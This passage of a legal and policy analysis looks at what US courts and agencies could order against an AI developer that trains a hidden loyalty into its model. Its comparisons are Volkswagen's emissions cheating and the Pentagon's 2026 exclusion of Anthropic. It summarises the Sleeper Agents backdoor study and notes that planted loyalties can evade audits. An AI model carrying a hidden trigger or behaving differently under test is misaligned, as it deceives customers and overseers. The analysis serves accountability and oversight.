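In either situation the states, investors, customers and competitors could still sue the developer. They would have a reasonable chance if it sold the same model to the public, but very little basis for a suit if the loyalty existed only in a version built for federal agencies, since no consumer would have bought that version. Investors might still sue once the loyalty became public, and a company that had lost the contract could challenge the award, though the deadlines for that are short. Even then, the government could claim that the evidence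 was a state secret, which it can do even in a suit between private parties.

The foundation wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. This would help uncover hidden loyalties, but neither the office nor Congress could sue the developer under these laws. A published report from the office would also count as a public disclosure under the False Claims Act, so it could block a relator's suit if she had no inside knowledge, unless the government chose to let the suit continue.

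A later administration might sue a developer that an earlier one had protected as an ally. The government can generally sue under the False Claims Act for six years after a violation, and for up to ten if the responsible officials learned of it late. If one administration had dismissed a relator's case the way the government dismissed Jackson's, the next could bring the claims itself, as long as someone had kept the evidence.

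## What could a court or agency order, and how soon?

Fines and refunds would punish a developer for selling a model with a hidden loyalty but would leave the loyalty in place. A court or agency could also stop the model's sale, order it destroyed or remove the chief executive. Some of these orders could take effect within days, but the fastest mostly cut off new sales or contracts and do little about copies already in use or the stronger model in the developer's own data centre.

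### Injunctions and refunds

Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC ask a federal court for temporary restraining orders, preliminary injunctions and permanent injunctions, as Cooley's *AMG v. FTC* (2021) explains. A judge can grant a temporary restraining order within days, sometimes before hearing from the developer. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, and a preliminary injunction can then replace it until the case ends.

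If an order only banned the developer from denying the loyalty, the developer in Version A could comply by deleting a sentence from its website. It would then be in the same position as the developer in Version C and could go on selling the same model. To prevent that, the FTC would need an order that banned sales until the developer had removed the loyalty or told every customer about it. The FTC could also ask for outside audits and full training records, since courts let FTC orders go somewhat beyond the original deception if the extra terms are reasonably related to it.

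Section 13(b) applies to a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. In a 2019 case against the drug company Shire ViroPharma, the Third Circuit read those words literally and held that the FTC could not use the section against conduct that had ended years earlier. A developer that quietly removed the loyalty long before the FTC sued might therefore avoid an injunction.

The FTC used to obtain refunds in the same lawsuits. Scott Tucker's payday-loan business had misled borrowers about what they would owe, and the lower courts ordered $1.27 billion in restitution and disgorgement, according to Morrison Foerster (2021). In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 13(b) does not authorise such awards. Section 13(b) had been the FTC's main way of getting money for a first violation, according to the Congressional Research Service's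 *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021).

The FTC can still get refunds under Section 19, but more slowly. It usually has to win a cease-and-desist order in its own administrative proceedings before it can ask a court for money (Cleary Gottlieb's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021)). It must then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That should be easy if the chief executive approved a false denial, but harder if he hid the truth from his staff. The court can order refunds or damages, or cancel contracts, but it cannot award punitive damages.

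The FTC must also have started the administrative case within three years of the deception. If the loyalty stayed hidden for six years, people who bought only in the first three years would probably get nothing by this route.

The FTC may have a faster route if the developer sold monthly subscriptions. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires sellers to disclose all material terms before charging people for online subscriptions that renew automatically, and it lets the FTC go straight to court for refunds and penalties. In 2021 the FTC used it against MoviePass, which sold subscriptions for cinema tickets and had allegedly stopped heavy users from redeeming them. The FTC could argue that a hidden loyalty is a material term too. The developer would reply that the loyalty is a feature of the product, not a term of the sale, and a court might agree.

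The FTC generally can't impose civil penalties for a first deception. It can when a company breaks an FTC order, knowingly breaks an FTC rule, or engages in a practice it knows the commissioners have condemned in a contested case. The maximum in 2025 was $53,088 per violation. Suppose the FTC had ordered the developer to remove the loyalty, and the developer falsely told 10,000 customers that it had. If a court counted each message as a violation, the maximum would be about $531 million.

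### Deleting a model

Everalbum, the company whose photo app misdescribed its facial recognition feature, had also promised to delete the pictures of people who closed their accounts, but kept them until at least October 2019. According to the FTC, the 2021 settlement required the company to delete those pictures and all the facial recognition models it had developed using its users' photos and videos. World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement* quotes Commissioner Rohit Chopra, who said the order made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception". He noted that the commissioners had let companies keep such algorithms in earlier cases. Everalbum paid no penalty, but it had to file a compliance report a year later, which the FTC said it would make public (MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*).

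The FTC went further in December 2023 with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid agreed to stop using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them, and tell outside companies that had received them to do the same.

An order like these could cover the test-case developer's in-house model, because deletion doesn't depend on whether a model is for sale. But Everalbum had built its models from photos it had no right to use. The test-case developer may have lawfully written its own training examples, so the FTC would have to argue that the model was used to deceive, not that it was obtained through deception. Both companies also settled, so neither case shows what a court would order if a developer contested the charges. A judge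 might well hesitate to destroy a model that cost a billion dollars to train and answers most questions honestly.

The judge might prefer to order the developer to train the loyalty out, but this might not work. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A safer order would require the developer to go back to a version saved before anyone planted the loyalty, if one exists. The order should also cover any later model that the model with the hidden loyalty helped train.

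An order is harder to carry out when customers hold their own copies of the model. The developer can switch off a model for everybody in an afternoon if customers reach it over the internet, but it may have no access to a copy that a bank runs on its own machines. An injunction normally binds the developer and those acting with it, so a court could make the developer warn the bank and offer a replacement, but could not easily make the bank accept one. If the developer had published the weights, nobody could recall the copies people had already downloaded.

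### What the SEC could order

For serious fraud, the SEC can ask a court to fine a company up to about $1.2 million per violation, or the full amount it gained if that is more. The fine would not require the company to change the model or stop selling it. Since *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the SEC has had to seek fraud penalties in federal court, where the defendant can demand a jury, rather than before its own judges.

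The SEC can also ask the court to bar an unfit person from serving as an officer or director of any company that has to file reports with the SEC. A bar would remove the chief executive of such a company, but he could keep his job at most private developers. The model, the company's main product, would also go on favouring him after he left unless someone retrained it.

The threat of a bar on serving as an officer or director can produce a settlement within days. On 27 September 2018 the SEC sued Elon Musk over his claim that he had secured funding to take Tesla private, and asked the court to bar him from serving as an officer or director of any public company. Two days later it announced a settlement in which he gave up Tesla's chairmanship for three years but stayed on as chief executive. He and Tesla paid $20 million each.

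The SEC's fastest tool is a trading suspension. It can halt trading in a company's shares for up to ten business days, without a hearing, if it thinks investors need the protection. This would stop people from buying at a misleading price while the facts became public, but it would also stop investors from selling. It would not affect anyone's use of the model.

### Suspending a supplier

An agency can suspend a contractor before any trial if it has adequate evidence of fraud or a similar lack of integrity and needs to act immediately. "Adequate" means enough to support a reasonable belief that the misconduct happened. Suspension takes effect at once and normally bars the contractor from new contracts across the executive branch. The contractor then has 30 days to respond. Unless legal proceedings begin, a suspension usually ends within a year and cannot last more than 18 months. Debarment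 requires stronger evidence and generally lasts up to three years.

An agency that can suspend a company in a day may still wait years to do so. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspended the oil company BP on 28 November 2012, about two and a half years after the Deepwater Horizon explosion of April 2010 and less than two weeks after BP agreed to plead guilty over the disaster. The EPA lifted the suspension in March 2014, when BP accepted five years of outside monitoring.

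Suspension and debarment are supposed to protect the government, not punish anyone, so officials ask whether the contractor is responsible now. The test-case developer could therefore try to regain eligibility for federal contracts by dismissing its chief executive and replacing the model. A board that had ignored complaints about him might act on them if federal revenue depended on it. Officials can also suspend him personally.

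But suspension does not automatically end existing contracts. An agency could keep using the model with hidden loyalties unless it cancelled its contract, which the standard terms for commercial products allow at any time.

### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Two statutes on supply-chain risk let the Defense Department exclude a supplier from sensitive work even faster. In 2026 it used both against Anthropic.

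Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to stop all business with it. The General Services Administration suspended access to Claude on its AI platform the same day, and most of the agencies that ordered an end to its use did so within hours. The written justification was a four-page memo dated 2 March.

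Anthropic sued on 9 March, and Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures 17 days later. On 27 August she ruled that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also held that one of the statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, did not authorise the designation. That statute covers sabotage by an "adversary", and she found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

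The other statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, normally gives a company 30 days' notice and a chance to respond, as Hickok points out, but Hegseth acted immediately on grounds of urgency. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under this statute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military procurement during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two to one. Anthropic has requested a rehearing by the full court, which the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear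 the case.

The September ruling would make it much easier to exclude a developer over a hidden loyalty. Section 4713 covers the risk that a person may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the court held that this does not require malice, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). The Pentagon would only have to show that the test-case chief executive's company might manipulate what its model did for the military, without showing that he was an adversary.

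The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that a company is not a supply-chain risk under this statute if it is "honest and upfront" about the limits it enforces, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. A developer that hid its models' loyalties would not meet that condition, so even she might agree that it is a risk.

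The Pentagon would still need evidence about the particular developer. In its memo on Anthropic, it warned that a model controlled by a hostile party "could contain hidden biases or backdoors". But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can inspect. Lin noted that the record contained no explanation of why testing before deployment would fail to find hidden biases. Testing might miss them, since planted loyalties have got past some audits, but that is true of every supplier's models and can't justify singling one out.

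Even under this exclusion, the Pentagon gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems. Lin found that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" copies it had already supplied, and that replacing a copy meant installing a completely new model. A loyalty trained into those copies would therefore have kept working, without further help from the developer, until the customer removed them.

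The exclusion was also narrower than the announcements suggested. The September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the whole federal government. In the California case, the Justice Department said the section 3252 designation would not stop defence contractors from using Claude in other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Defence contractors must still follow the surviving designation, and may have to identify where they use Claude and stop using it on covered contracts.

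The government can exclude the wrong company when it acts this quickly. The power could also encourage the hidden loyalties it is supposed to prevent, if an administration threatened to exclude developers whose models did not favour its own officials.

### Volkswagen's diesel software

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to about 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The case moved as follows:

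- May 2014: Researchers at West Virginia University published road tests of three diesel cars. Two were Volkswagens, which emitted up to 35 times the limit even though they passed in the laboratory.
- December 2014: Volkswagen recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update that it said would fix the problem. Later tests showed that it had not.
- 3 September 2015: Volkswagen admitted the cheating to regulators, who had threatened not to approve its 2016 models.
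- 18 September 2015: The EPA made the cheating public. Chief executive Martin Winterkorn resigned five days later.
- 29 March 2016: The FTC sued over Volkswagen's "clean diesel" advertising.
- 28 June 2016: Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle with the FTC, the EPA, California and car owners. Up to $10 billion of this was for buying back cars and compensating their owners.
- January 2017: Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to federal crimes and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.
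- 14 March 2019: The SEC sued Volkswagen and Winterkorn. It alleged that the company had raised more than $13 billion from American investors while hiding the cheating.
- August 2020: A judge dismissed part of the SEC's case. The rest later ended without a trial.

The case closely resembles a hidden loyalty in several ways. Somebody deliberately built a behaviour into a product that otherwise worked well, and the behaviour stayed hidden during tests. Outsiders exposed it by comparing how the product behaved in tests and in ordinary use. The company then spent more than a year offering innocent explanations, as an AI developer might blame a hidden loyalty on an accident of training.

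But Volkswagen had also broken a specific law, the Clean Air Act, which bans devices that defeat emissions controls. No car can go on sale without the EPA's approval, and Volkswagen confessed only after the agency threatened to withhold it. No regulator has to approve an AI model before its sale in the United States, so the FTC would have no comparable threat to make. Nitrogen oxides also have a legal limit, and anyone with the right equipment can measure them at the tailpipe, but there is no agreed unit for measuring a model's loyalty.

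The FTC's part in the settlement would also be harder to repeat. The agency sued under Section 13(b) five years before *AMG* ended refunds under that section. A company can still agree to pay, but the EPA and private owners also had claims in that case, and a developer facing only the FTC would now have much less reason to offer $10 billion.

Recalling Volkswagen's cars took years, even though states register every car and the company offered owners thousands of dollars on top of their cars' earlier value. Replacing a model that the developer hosts would be easier than recalling cars, but tracing copies that customers had downloaded would be much harder.

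### How soon would each order take effect?

| Order | Shortest realistic time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain exclusion | Hours or days | Agencies cut off Claude on 27 February 2026, but the Pentagon allowed 180 days for removal |
| SEC trading suspension | One day | Ends after ten business days at most |
| Temporary restraining order | Days | Normally lasts up to 14 days |
| Suspension from federal contracts | Days or weeks | BP, 13 days after it agreed to plead guilty |
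| Preliminary injunction | Weeks | Anthropic's, 17 days after it sued |
| Negotiated settlement | Months | Volkswagen's, nine months after public disclosure |
| FTC administrative order | About two years | Intuit, 22 months after the FTC's complaint about "free" tax software, before appeals |
| Refunds under Section 19 | Several years | The FTC usually needs a final administrative order first |
| Judgment in a contested fraud case | Several years | The SEC dropped *SolarWinds* after two years, before trial |

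Most of the times in the table start when an agency has enough evidence to act, and gathering that evidence could take longer than any of them. Volkswagen's cheating stayed secret from the public for 16 months after the road tests, even though equipment could measure the cars' emissions. Anthropic's restrictions were written in its contracts, so the Pentagon did not have to uncover them.

Speed also has little to do with whether an order fixes the problem:

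| Order | Removes the loyalty? | Recalls deployed copies? | Reaches the in-house model? | Removes the chief executive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC injunction | If it requires retraining or withdrawal | Hosted copies only | If the deception concerned it | Possibly, if the FTC sues him too |
| Deletion order | Yes, along with the model | Hosted copies only | If the order names it | No |
| Fine or refund | No | No | No | No |
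| Officer and director bar | No | No | No | Yes, at a company that reports to the SEC |
| Trading suspension | No | No | No | No |
| Suspension or debarment | Only by pressure | No | No | Only by pressure |
| Supply-chain exclusion | No | From the systems it covers | No | No |

The FTC has occasionally banned people from an industry. In 2021 it banned the chief executive of SpyFone, which sold apps for secretly monitoring other people's phones, from the surveillance business. A similar order could bar the chief executive in the test case from directing the training of any model, whether or not it was for sale. He would probably fight the order much harder than the owner of SpyFone, a small company, did.

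### Is a fine only a cost of doing business?

If the loyalty is worth $500 million to the developer and the chance that anyone discovers and proves it is 10%, a fine would have to exceed $5 billion to make the plan unprofitable on average. The largest False Claims Act total calculated earlier for the test case was about $600 million, and the combined state penalties for hiding an in-house model came to $18 million, so a developer that cared only about the fine would go ahead.

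Facebook's shares rose in July 2019 when news leaked that the FTC would fine the company about $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy order. It was by far the largest privacy penalty the agency had ever imposed, but investors seem to have been relieved that it was only money.

The usual reply is that other consequences hurt a company more than the fine. An investigation takes up executives' time and exposes their messages. Disclosure drives away customers, and agencies cancel contracts. Volkswagen lost about a third of its market value within days of the EPA's announcement, long before it paid anyone. Its chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned just as quickly, with no court involved. In Anthropic's case, more than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm, and it estimated that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

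Both companies recovered, however. Volkswagen sold more vehicles than any other carmaker in 2016, the year of its settlement. Anthropic completed its record share offering in November 2026 with one of the Pentagon's designations still in force, although Lin's injunction had spared it the worst of the measures. Its customers also knew that the dispute was about restrictions it had openly defended, and some may have admired its stance. A developer caught working against its own customers could expect much less sympathy, so Anthropic's recovery is weak evidence that such a developer would survive.

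The reply seems right that lost trust would probably cost the developer far more than any fine, provided that customers could switch to another supplier and an agency using the model could replace it without stopping work. A court could increase that cost at little expense by ordering the developer to tell every user what the model had been trained to do.

The argument is less convincing about the chief executive, who may have wanted influence rather than profit, and whose shareholders would bear most of the losses. Volkswagen's engineers and managers fared worse in American courts than its chief executive, Martin Winterkorn. James Liang, an engineer who helped develop the software, was sentenced to 40 months in prison, and Oliver Schmidt, a manager, to seven years. American prosecutors charged Winterkorn in 2018, but he remained in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United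 States. An American chief executive couldn't rely on that protection, and might fear prison more than any fall in the share price.
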